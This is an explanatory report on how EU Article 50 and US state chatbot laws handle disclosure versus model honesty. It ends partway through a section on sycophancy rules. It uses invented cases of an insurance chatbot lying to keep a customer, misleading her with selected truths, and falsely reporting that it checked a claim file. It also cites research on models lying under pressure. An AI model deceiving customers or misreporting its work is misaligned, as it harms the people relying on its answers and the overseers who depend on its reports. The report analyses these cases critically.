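# AI disclosure rules and the honesty of AI models: what the law requires of what a model says

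## What a disclosure rule asks and what honesty asks

A disclosure rule is a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, or that an AI made a given text, picture or recording. The European Union and several US states have such rules, mostly aimed at chatbots and synthetic media. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is the best known and has applied since 2 August 2026. Some rules also require marking, which means adding a machine-readable sign, such as a watermark or metadata, that lets software recognise AI-generated content.

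Unlike a disclosure rule, an honesty duty would legally require a model's statements to match what the model has grounds to believe. A chatbot can satisfy a disclosure rule by announcing in its first line that it is an AI, then give a customer a false answer in its second. People tend to confuse the two duties because both are called transparency and both address worries about deception. Working out what a law requires of the chatbot's second line means keeping a few terms distinct.

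### Accuracy, honesty and deception

An assertion is a statement that a model presents to someone as true. A model makes an assertion when it answers a question about the moon's distance, but not when it writes a story about a glass moon at a user's request.

An assertion is accurate if it matches the facts. It is honest if it matches what the model itself represents as true, as far as anyone can establish that. Researchers often call accurate assertions "truthful". *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering the internal states of language models, distinguishes a truthful model, which asserts only what is correct, whether or not it believes it, from an honest model, which asserts only what it believes, whether or not it is correct.

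Suppose a model's timetable puts the last train at 22:10, but the railway moved the train to 21:40 this morning. If a traveller asks and the model answers 22:10, its answer is wrong but honest. Suppose instead that the same model, with the same old timetable, is on a hotel's website and answers 21:40 so that the traveller will give up and book a room. That answer is dishonest, even though 21:40 happens to be the new departure time.

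Let T be the facts, B what the model represents as true, and S what it states. A statement is accurate if S = T and honest if S = B. If a model is honest and also well informed (B = T), its statements are therefore accurate. If a statement is false, the model was wrong about the facts (B ≠ T), stated something other than what it represented as true (S ≠ B), or both. *Representation Engineering* likewise sorts false output into capability failures and dishonesty. The hotel's chatbot had both faults, but they cancelled out, so its statement was true.

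The distinction would matter less if better models were also more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models from early 2025 and before, using prompts that pressured them to lie. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, which in this paper means the match between what a model believes (B) and what is true (T), and of −0.60 with honesty. Models have improved a great deal since, and results from prompts designed to elicit lies are weak evidence of how often a model lies in ordinary use. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a law that pushes developers towards accuracy will also make models more honest.

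Some definitions of honesty are much broader than this one. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects competing definitions, including one that covers truthfulness, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right), self-knowledge, explainability and the absence of deception. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards on AI falsehoods, uses the narrow definition, under which a system is honest if it makes only statements it believes. The narrow definition works better for sorting laws, because under the broad one every rule about accuracy would also count as a rule about honesty.

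*Truthful AI* points out that a system can satisfy the narrow version trivially by making no statements at all. But silence can mislead, and so can a selection of truths. A car seller who mentions that the car passed its inspection in March, but not that it crashed in April, has asserted nothing false. A third term, deception, covers such cases. It means causing a false belief by a lie, a misleading truth or an omission when the model's information indicated otherwise. The last condition excludes honest mistakes. Ren and colleagues count only outright falsehoods, so the car seller would pass their test.

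Hallucination, in which a model makes a false assertion fluently and without a sign of doubt, is harder to classify as a lie or an honest mistake. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a commonly used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be making something up than to have learned a false belief. If so, the model has no belief for its statement to match. An invented answer of that kind is not a lie, but "honest mistake" seems too generous, since the model had no grounds for sounding sure.

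### What it can mean for a model to believe something

All of this assumes that a model represents some things as true, and whether that amounts to belief is disputed. *Truthful AI* left open what beliefs, if any, the systems of its day had, and suggested that it could be useful to take the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as a believer where that helps to predict its behaviour. Ren and colleagues' working definition of a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise, provided that it answers related questions consistently. In support, they note that a model which names Paris as the capital of France will also use that fact elsewhere, for instance when a user wants directions to the capital. A sceptic can reply that stable, usable information is still not belief in the sense in which a person believes something.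 The sceptic can add that some answers shift with the wording of the question, which makes it hard to identify one as the belief. Ren and colleagues accept that the debate is open, and where a model's answers are inconsistent they record no belief and no lie.

For legal purposes, much of this dispute can be left unresolved for now. A model's own information includes at least the documents in its input and the record of what it has done, and reading a policy document or a log file doesn't require a theory of mind.

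### The insurance chatbot

From here on, this report uses one invented example for every law. An insurer puts a chatbot on its website. A software company supplied the chatbot and built it on a large AI developer's language model. A banner above the chat window reads "You are talking to an AI assistant", and the first message repeats this, so no customer mistakes the chatbot for a person. The insurer's home policy covers damage from burst pipes and leaking appliances but excludes flooding from rivers. A customer who lives near a river asks whether the policy covers flood damage.

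In **the mistaken answer**, the chatbot misreads the policy's clause on escaping water as including floods and replies that the policy covers flood damage.

In **the lie**, the customer has just mentioned a cheaper quote from a competitor. The chatbot has read the exclusion clause correctly, but it replies that the policy covers flood damage so that the customer won't leave.

In **the misleading truth**, the chatbot replies that the policy covers water damage from burst pipes, that water damage is among the insurer's most common claims, and that the insurer pays most of those claims within a month. Every sentence is true, but the customer leaves the chat believing that her policy covers flooding from the river.

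**The false report** is the opposite case. Some weeks later, the insurer has the chatbot prepare a claim, and a claims manager asks whether it checked the customer's file. The chatbot says it did, but the log shows that it never opened the file.

| Case | Do the statements match the facts? | Do they match the model's own information? | Who ends up with a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken answer | No | Yes | The customer |
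| Lie | No | No | The customer |
| Misleading truth | Yes, each one | Yes, each one | The customer |
| False report | No | No | The insurer |

The banner is in place for the mistaken answer, the lie and the misleading truth. The first two may consist of exactly the same words, so someone who had only the transcript and the policy could not tell them apart. That would take evidence from inside the system about what information the chatbot had. The misleading truth deceives even though each of its sentences passes both tests in the table.

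### Four questions to put to any rule

A reader can work out what a law demands of these four conversations by asking:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. What does that party have to say, or make the system say?
3. To whom?
4. Against what does one check the statement: its origin, the facts, or the model's own information?

Article 50's chatbot rule places the duty on the provider, which in the AI Act means the party that puts the system on the market (here the software company). The insurer is the deployer because it uses the system professionally. The notice must tell the people using the chat that they are interacting with an AI system. An inspector would check whether an AI is answering and whether the notice appears clearly and in time. All four conversations pass this check, which concerns the origin of the answers.

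A rule might require an insurer's chatbot to describe the cover correctly. The inspector would check the answer against the policy, so a mistaken answer would break the rule just as a lie would. A true but misleading answer would pass unless the rule also applied to the overall impression the answer leaves. The rule wouldn't apply to a false report by the chatbot about its own work, because that report doesn't describe the cover.

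A third rule might require the chatbot's assertions to match its own information. To check this, the inspector would need the documents in the chatbot's input and the log of its actions. The lie and the false report would fail, but the mistaken answer would pass.

Letting the mistaken answer pass may seem strange, since the customer with the flooded kitchen loses money whether the chatbot was mistaken or dishonest. The rule about facts protects her better. Checking an answer against the model's own information is useful when nobody can look up the facts, or when someone used the chatbot to avoid looking them up. The claims manager, for example, asked the chatbot about the file because she did not want to go through it herself.

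A model cannot owe a legal duty, so even a rule about a model's honesty has to apply to a company, and it matters which one. When an insurer offers its customers a chatbot made by a software company, the software company can change how the chatbot behaves, but the insurer chose to use it with customers. The developer of the underlying model may never learn that the conversation took place.

### How "transparency" came to stand for all of it

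Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, complain that the word carries too many meanings to express a precise policy aim, so that policymakers and engineers talk past each other. The AI Act bears them out. Its recitals are numbered explanations that come before the binding articles, and Recital 27, in the text from the Council of the EU, packs at least five things into "transparency":

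- making a system traceable
- making it explainable
- making people aware that they are dealing with an AI
- informing deployers of what the system can and cannot do
- informing affected people of their rights

In the AI Act's *Recital 72*, "transparency" means designing high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the transparency rules for general-purpose models instead concern documentation for authorities and for companies that build products on these large models, along with information about training data.

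The four questions distinguish these duties, which involve different messages and different recipients. The duty to inform deployers of a system's limits is the closest to the chatbot's answers. An insurer could learn from this disclosure that the chatbot sometimes misreads exclusion clauses. But the disclosure describes the system in general, and the duty does not require any particular answer about floods to be true or honest.

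Labelling rules do not quite supply what people want from transparency. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Asked which two things matter most in using AI tools, all three groups most often chose trusting that the output is true or accurate and protecting personal data. But users chose accuracy significantly more often than the other groups, and policymakers were the most likely to choose knowing that an AI had generated the output. The policymakers were few and came largely through the researchers' own networks, so the result is suggestive at best. It does fit Smith and colleagues' criticism that policy in this area too often treats transparency as a matter of disclosure labels.

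The stated aims of the labelling rules add to the confusion, because a reader could easily conclude from them that the EU has forbidden chatbots to deceive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text on how to apply Article 50, give the purpose as "to reduce the risks of impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale, and fraud". The Commission's web page introducing them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, adds that knowing about the AI will help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI" and avoid misinformation or deception. Journalists shorten these aims. In the headline of *AI Transparency*, its report on the draft guidelines, the German technology site heise wrote that the Commission was specifying rules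 "against digital deception".

The Commission's account is right about one kind of deception. If someone takes a machine for a person, or a synthetic video for a recording, the false belief is about origin, and a label corrects it. A label can help only indirectly with a false statement. A customer who reads that she is talking to an AI may trust it somewhat less and perhaps look up the policy for herself. But the label is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. If the chatbot gets five answers in a hundred wrong, she can trust all hundred a little less, but she can't use the label to identify the five.

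The European Commission's guidelines list insurance, along with financial advice, legal assistance, health advice and complaints handling, among the contexts where users are at increased risk of being misled. In these contexts, the Commission writes, a single notice at the start is unlikely to be enough, and providers will probably need to remind users periodically that they are dealing with an AI. The person living by the river would read that reminder two or three times while talking to the insurance chatbot, but it would not change the chatbot's answer about floods.

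The think tank Interface's *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026) states that labelling does not tell users whether content is accurate, misleading or deceptive, and calls disclosure necessary but not sufficient for trust. The Commission's position is consistent with this. Its final guidelines describe marking as concerned with how content came about and its artificial origin. They also warn that complying with Article 50 does not show that a system or its output is lawful, and that a label should have no bearing on whether content is illegal under other rules. The Commission names the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices as one of those rules. The directive prohibits misleading actions and omissions about a product's main characteristics, whether or not the use of AI is disclosed.

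## Sorting the duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 contains five duties to inform people. Paragraph 1 covers chatbots and other systems that people talk to, paragraph 2 covers machine-readable marks, and paragraph 3 covers emotion recognition. Paragraph 4 contains two duties, one for deepfakes and one for certain published texts. Paragraph 5 sets out how and when people must receive the information.

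The European Commission's guidelines give the fullest explanation of these duties. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but put off formal adoption until all the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). The download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), offered them in more than twenty languages when it was last updated on 5 November. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority, so a duty that appears in the guidelines but not in the wording of Article 50 is open to challenge.

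| Duty | Who owes it? | What must they convey? | To whom? | What does one check it against? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice, 50(1) | Provider | That the person is dealing with an AI | People who interact with it directly | Who or what is answering |
| Marking, 50(2) | Provider | That AI generated or altered the content, in a form software can read | Anyone who runs a check on the content | The content's origin |
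| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, 50(3) | Deployer | That such a system is operating | People exposed to it | Whether one is operating |
| Deepfake label, 50(4) | Deployer | That AI generated or altered the image, audio or video | Viewers and listeners | The content's origin, if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful |
| Public-interest text label, 50(4) | Deployer | That AI generated or altered the text | Readers | The text's origin, unless a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

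None of these checks involves the model's own information, so none tests for honesty. Facts other than origin matter at a few points, mostly because of how the Commission interprets the article.

### The chatbot notice

Article 50(1) makes the provider responsible for designing the notice into any AI system that interacts directly with people. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The software company is the provider of the insurance chatbot because it sells the chatbot under its own brand. If the insurer had commissioned the chatbot and launched it under its own name, the insurer would be responsible for the notice.

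The duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI applies only when the interaction is direct. If a call-centre employee reads out an answer from an AI tool on her screen, the company doesn't have to tell the caller about the tool, because he is talking to the employee. But the European Commission says that a company can't omit the notice merely because staff could step in. For the company to omit it, staff have to review the AI's replies properly and send them themselves.

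The provider doesn't have to give notice where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that an AI is answering. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, so that it applies only where there is almost no doubt. It covers an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI, but not a public helpdesk chatbot. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt, so an AI used undercover may pass for a person. However, a police chatbot that the public uses to report crimes still needs the notice.

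Providers can choose the form of the notice, within limits. The insurer's banner, "You are talking to an AI assistant", is enough because it includes the word "AI". A line in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is a vague reference to an "assistant" or a technical remark that the system uses LLMs (large language models, the kind of AI behind most chatbots).

### When a customer asks whether she is talking to a person

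Under Article 50(1), providers must also design a system to disclose what it is whenever someone asks about its nature or about the origin of the interaction, the European Commission writes in paragraph 40 of the guidelines. If a customer types "Is this a real person?", the chatbot has to tell her that it is an AI. It also has to tell her if she hasn't asked but the conversation suggests that she is confused, for example because she thanks the chatbot and wonders when its shift ends.

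The EU rule applies to every form of deception about whether a customer is talking to an AI. A chatbot that claims to be human is lying. One that says "I'm with the customer care team" might be telling a sort of truth, but the Commission does not accept ambiguous signals as disclosure. Staying silent also breaks the rule if the customer is visibly confused. A similar rule for flood cover would prohibit both the lie and the misleading truth in the insurance example.

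Even so, the test is whether the chatbot's statement is accurate. Suppose its instructions describe it as Anna, aged 34, from Lyon, and nothing else in its information contradicts them. If it says it is human, that might be honest in the narrow sense that it matches what the model represents as true. The provider would still be in breach, because the statement is false.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone, such as making bookings, negotiating or buying things. Paragraph 31 of the guidelines requires providers to design agents that disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If the insurer's agent writes to a roofer to negotiate the price of a repair, it has to say that it is an AI and that it acts for the insurer.

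This goes further than the chatbot notice, because whom an agent works for is a fact about a business relationship. Its legal basis is also weaker. Article 50(1) refers to informing people that they are dealing with an AI system, and the Commission derives the rest from a need for transparency about who delegated authority and who is accountable, so a provider could argue that the Commission is adding to the text. Even on the Commission's reading, the duty does not cover what the agent says while negotiating. The agent could tell the roofer that the insurer never pays more than €4,000 for such a job, when its instructions allow €6,000, and still meet the disclosure duty in paragraph 31.

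### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and to make it detectable as AI-generated or altered. A mark without a means of detecting it doesn't comply. People normally can't see the mark, so they get the information only if they run a detection tool. The European Commission therefore treats the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens the tool as the "first exposure" by which the information must be available.

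The marking and detection methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. In the guidelines, "reliable" means that the method accurately distinguishes AI-generated content from other content, not that the content itself is correct. A watermark on a wrong answer about flood cover still works as intended if it leads the detector to identify the answer as AI-generated.

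The exception for standard editing depends partly on whether the edit changes a text's meaning, but not on whether the result is true. Spell-checking and translation need no mark because they don't change the substance. Summaries need one, as does paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning. The chatbot's summary of the insurer's twenty-page policy needs a mark whether it reports the flood exclusion correctly or leaves it out.

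The duty does not cover source code, single words, messages that pass only between machines, or a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In the case of the lie, that reasoning might include a correct reading of the exclusion and a concern about losing the customer. It could be the best evidence that the answer was a lie and not a mistake, but Article 50 does not require anyone to keep it.

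*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how providers can meet the marking duty. For most content it requires both digitally signed metadata (information that travels with a file) and a watermark that people can't perceive. Ordinary chat text has no file to carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text doesn't need even that, but text longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process, so roughly 150 English words) does. Because watermarks are less reliable in text of modest length than in very long text, providers may restrict the detection tool for such text to verified expert users, so a customer who received a long answer about her policy might be unable to check it for a watermark.

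### Notice of emotion recognition

Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition systems and biometric categorisation systems to tell the people exposed to them that the system is operating. An emotion recognition system infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. A biometric categorisation system uses the same sort of data to sort people into groups, for instance by age. As an example of how to inform people, the European Commission describes a sign at each entrance to an exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups.

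The notice need not say why the system is used, and the Commission mentions no duty to report the system's results. Suppose the insurer runs a telephone line on which software predicts from callers' voices whether they are about to cancel. The insurer has to tell callers that the software is running, but not that it has classed them as likely to leave or whether that classification is correct.

Article 50(3) does not cover the lie that the chatbot in the insurance example told to keep a customer from leaving. The chatbot guessed her intentions from her remark about a cheaper quote, and what someone writes in a chat is not in itself biometric data. Systems that Article 50(3) does cover also face stricter rules than its notice requirement. Article 5, for example, bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools in most cases.

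### Deepfakes and the word "truthful"

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble something existing, such as a person, place or event, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Act's definition therefore makes truth relevant to this duty without relying on the guidelines.

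In paragraph 113, the European Commission distinguishes "authentic" from "truthful". Authenticity concerns the content's origin and how it was made, such as whether a real person said the words in a recording. Truthfulness concerns whether what the content shows or says is factually correct. Since the definition says "or", a cloned voice reading out an accurate statement can still be a deepfake. The deployer's intentions are irrelevant. "Existing" includes things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented adviser counts, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

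The Commission's advertising examples show that whether an advertiser must label content depends partly on whether it misrepresents the product. An AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is can be a deepfake. A picture of a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is not one, as long as it doesn't mislead viewers about the car. Labelling the first picture makes it comply with Article 50(4), but it may still be unlawful as misleading advertising.

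The definition covers only images, audio and video, so a written statement cannot be a deepfake, however false it is. If the insurer replaced its chat window with a realistic video of a human adviser who told the customer that the policy covered floods, the insurer would probably have to put a visible label on the video. The provider's watermark would not be enough, because a viewer can't see it. The label would correct the customer's belief that the adviser was real, but not her belief that the policy covered floods.

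The Act relaxes the labelling duty for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, where the label must not spoil the work. People who make deepfakes in a purely personal, non-professional capacity do not have to label them, even if they post them on social media. The provider of the tool must still mark the output.

### AI text on matters of public interest

The rest of Article 50(4) covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission reads "public interest" broadly, including politics, public health, the environment, consumer safety and much of economic and cultural life. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text on such a subject must label it unless two conditions hold. A person must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company must hold editorial responsibility for publishing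 it.

The exception is the closest Article 50 comes to requiring anyone to verify what an AI wrote. In paragraph 134, the Commission says that the reviewer must examine the substance of the text and know the subject, and that fact-checking is the minimum. A spelling check doesn't count, and neither does review by another AI system, even if a human editor then corrects the grammar. If an AI substantively rewrites the text after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies. The public must also be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

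Suppose the insurer's website carries an AI-written article about flood risk along the river, which wrongly states that ordinary home policies cover river floods. The insurer can either label the article or have someone competent check it. A specialist in home insurance would probably notice the error, but labelling is likely to be cheaper. A site that posts unchecked AI articles every day complies with this paragraph of Article 50 as long as it labels them.

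The exception in Article 50 refers to human review or editorial control. The Commission's guidelines added fact-checking as a minimum, but a court might read the exception less strictly. It also depends on whether the review took place, and the guidelines don't say that it lapses if a conscientious reviewer misses a mistake. A false statement can therefore appear unlabelled without breaching the article. Fact-checking compares the text with the facts, so it would not show whether the model wrote something that conflicted with the information it had.

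Much of what people read from AI systems falls outside this duty because nobody publishes it. "Published" means accessible to a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers. A newspaper that puts an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision on its website must label the summary or review it. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user at that user's request needs no such label, since only that user can see it. On this reading, a chatbot could give a million people the same false account of the council's decision in separate conversations without publishing anything. The chatbot notice and the marking duty would still apply to those conversations, but the duty to label or review would not.

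Product descriptions also mostly fall outside Article 50(4), unless they make claims about topics such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The insurer's web page describing its home policy would therefore normally need neither a label nor a review under Article 50(4), even though it is where a customer is most likely to check whether the policy covers floods.

### Clear notices, dates and fines

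Article 50(5) requires the information to reach people in a clear and distinguishable manner, at the latest at the first interaction or exposure, and to meet the accessibility rules that apply. The European Commission explains that people must be able to notice the information, understand it and tell it apart from what surrounds it. These requirements apply to the notice, so a chatbot's explanation of a policy can still be confusing when the notice is clear.

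The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. This extension didn't cover the chatbot notice, so an older chatbot that also generated text needed the notice in August and the marking in December. Content generated before August doesn't need a label, unless it is public-interest text published since then.

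National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission says its AI Office is responsible only where one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The insurance chatbot runs on another developer's model and is on an insurer's website, so a complaint about it would go to a national authority.

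The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If the software company behind the chatbot is a small firm with a turnover of €8 million, its fine for a missing banner could reach €240,000. A large provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Authorities set the amount based on factors such as the gravity and duration of the breach and whether the company was negligent or acted on purpose.

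### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the code, published on 10 June 2026, with input from companies, researchers, civil society and member states. The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes it as a voluntary tool that adds no obligations to the Act. One part helps providers with marking, and the other helps deployers label deepfakes and public-interest text. The code does not cover the chatbot notice or emotion recognition, so companies have to work out their own measures for those with the help of the guidelines.

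Signing the code does bring some legal benefit. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate, and authorities will focus on whether signatories follow it. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain how else they comply, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Authorities can also count adherence in a company's favour when they set a fine. The Commission calls signing a legally certain route, but Bontcheva and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

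By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the providers' part and 219 the deployers' part. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed as providers. The deployers include a Hungarian insurer, UNION Vienna Insurance Group Biztosító. An insurer that signs the deployers' part promises to label its deepfakes and its unreviewed public-interest texts, but makes no promise about what a chatbot tells customers about their cover.

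### The four insurance conversations

Suppose the customer by the river discovers that the chatbot lied to her and complains to the national authority, as the Act entitles her to do. An inspector then checks the transcript against Article 50.

The chatbot talks to the public, so the provider had to give her a notice. She saw one in the banner and another in the first message. If the chat was long, the inspector would also look for the periodic reminders that the European Commission expects in insurance. She never asked or seemed unsure whether she was talking to a person, so the notices satisfy Article 50(1).

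The false answer was one sentence long, too short to need a watermark under the code. The software company would have had to mark an answer of several paragraphs, and a detector would have confirmed that an AI wrote it. Article 50(3) does not apply because the chatbot used no biometric data. The deepfake rule does not cover text, and the rule on public-interest text does not cover a reply that only one customer could read. The banner was legible and appeared before the first answer, so it satisfies Article 50(5).

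The inspector finds no breach, even though the chatbot gave the customer a false answer about floods. She did not need to check the insurance policy, because nothing in Article 50 made the answer's truth relevant. She would have found a breach if the banner had been missing, or if the customer had asked whether she was talking to a human adviser and the chatbot had said yes.

The lie, the mistaken answer and the misleading truth all produce the same result under Article 50, because the provider's compliance doesn't depend on whether the model's sentences are true.

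The false report differs slightly because it misleads a claims manager, not a customer. If the manager has been trained and knows that the tool is an AI, the provider can probably rely on the exception for obvious cases. If the tool counts as an agent, the Commission says it should identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, including reporting. The chatbot could comply by heading its message "AI-generated report", even if the message claimed that it had checked a file it never opened. The report might need a watermark if it were long enough. The rule on published text does not apply because the report stays inside the company.

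Recital 137 of the Act makes clear that none of this makes the lie lawful. In paragraph 25 of the guidelines, the European Commission lists Article 5, which sets out the Act's prohibited practices, among the other provisions that may apply. EU consumer law also requires traders to give customers clear information about a service's main characteristics before they sign a contract. Whether a home insurance policy covers flood damage is almost certainly one of those characteristics.

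## Sorting the chatbot disclosure laws of US states

In the United States, most rules on chatbot disclosure come from the states. California passed the first, SB 1001, in 2018. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California online, but only if the person using the bot

- intends to mislead the other person about the bot's "artificial identity",
- does so "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication", and
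- wants to bring about a sale or influence a vote.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* shows that all three conditions must hold. The second is unusual for a disclosure rule because it concerns the content of a message as well as its origin. SB 1001 still does not stop a disclosed bot from lying, because anyone who discloses that a bot is a bot "shall not be liable under this section". The intent must also be that of the person using the bot, so SB 1001 would not apply if a chatbot produced a lie that nobody at the company intended.

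California's bot law defines a bot as an "automated online account" that runs with almost no human involvement, such as a spam account on Twitter, and exempts companies that provide online platforms, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). Schwartz (2019) noted that the law largely does not affect public-service bots, since they rarely try to influence purchases or votes. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would amend the law, stalled in committee in August 2025.

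### Twelve laws on companion chatbots

The newer state laws mostly don't depend on anyone's intent to deceive. They apply to companion chatbots, which California defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve such laws at the start of September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already applied, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced this year in 37 states.

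A system can be a companion chatbot even if nobody markets it as one. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) write that California's definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Five states, including Colorado, use broader wording that covers any bot that simulates human conversation. However, Tobey and colleagues found that every state except Hawaii exempts business uses or other narrow functions.

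California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's special provisions for minors with a much longer set. Another act, SB 867 (LegiScan, *CA SB867*, 2026), amended SB 243's definitions on the same day. The old provisions for minors end on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't begin until 1 July. For those six months, SB 243 and SB 1119 will give children in California little beyond the general rules on notices and suicide prevention.

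### Rules that require a notice

All twelve laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI. California's amended text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a notice only if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". Washington requires one in every case, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). The notice must appear at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, or every hour if the operator knows that the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed at minors.

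These duties fall on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. In the EU, the software company that supplied the insurance chatbot had to build in the notice. Under a state law of this kind, the insurer would have to make sure customers saw it.

Colorado's attorney general has proposed rules that partly address whether a notice works. Rule 10 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would allow for improvements based on testing whether users remain aware that they are talking to an AI. Such a test might show that people forget the banner after ten minutes, but it would not show whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

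### Rules that forbid one false statement

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) also restricts what the chatbot may say. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent it from "claiming to be human", even when a user asks, and from producing "any output that refutes or conflicts with the disclosure". This resembles the EU rule for a customer who asks whether she is talking to a person. But Washington's rule is written into the statute, while the EU rule depends on how the European Commission interprets Article 50(1), so companies have less room to dispute what Washington requires.

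An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, required operators to prohibit such claims and did not mention reasonable measures. The final wording is more lenient, because an operator that had trained and tested its chatbot properly could defend itself if the chatbot made such a claim once. The legislature also dropped a requirement to tell users who sought medical advice that the chatbot was not a health care professional.

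Washington's rule protects users of any age, while several other states have similar rules only for minors. According to Mayer Brown (2026), Oregon bars an AI companion from making statements to a minor that "would lead a reasonable person to believe" that another human is talking. That wording would cover hints as well as outright claims. California's SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human".

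The last item on California's list is easy to check, because no chatbot is human. The others are harder, because philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI could be conscious. A chatbot that told a child it was unsure would probably comply, since it wouldn't be claiming to be conscious. New York's newest law leaves less room for that answer, because it restricts deceiving minors about a companion's "mechanical and non-sentient nature", a phrase that treats the question as settled. If a model did internally represent itself as conscious, telling a child so would be honest but would put its operator at legal risk in either state.

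Several states also prohibit claims that a chatbot is a licensed professional or provides licensed care. Most of these rules concern mental health. Tobey and colleagues list eight states with separate laws on mental-health chatbots: Delaware, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. Colorado's companion law covers more professions, including dietitians and attorneys. According to its official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, the law bans statements that output is "provided by, endorsed by, or equivalent to" the services of certain licensed professionals.

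A chatbot can imply that it is a doctor without saying so, for example by asking about symptoms, mentioning "my other patients" and recommending a dose. In April 2026, the Colorado General Assembly summarised the bill as prohibiting operators from "indicating or implying" such claims, but the summary of the final act mentions only stating them. The attorney general's proposed Rule 12 would probably still cover the remark about other patients, because it focuses on what a reasonable user would believe.

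Rule 12 also tries to separate false claims from role-play and fiction. If a user asks for a scene from a hospital drama, the chatbot can write the surgeon's lines without claiming to be a surgeon. Any rule about a model's statements needs a similar distinction to avoid prohibiting fiction.

### Rules that restrict a way of speaking

New York's governor signed a second chatbot law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, according to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery or sycophancy. Washington and California also have rules about praising minors.

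| State | What the rule covers | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Take reasonable measures against it when it knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors |
| California | "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | Take reasonable measures against it with child users |
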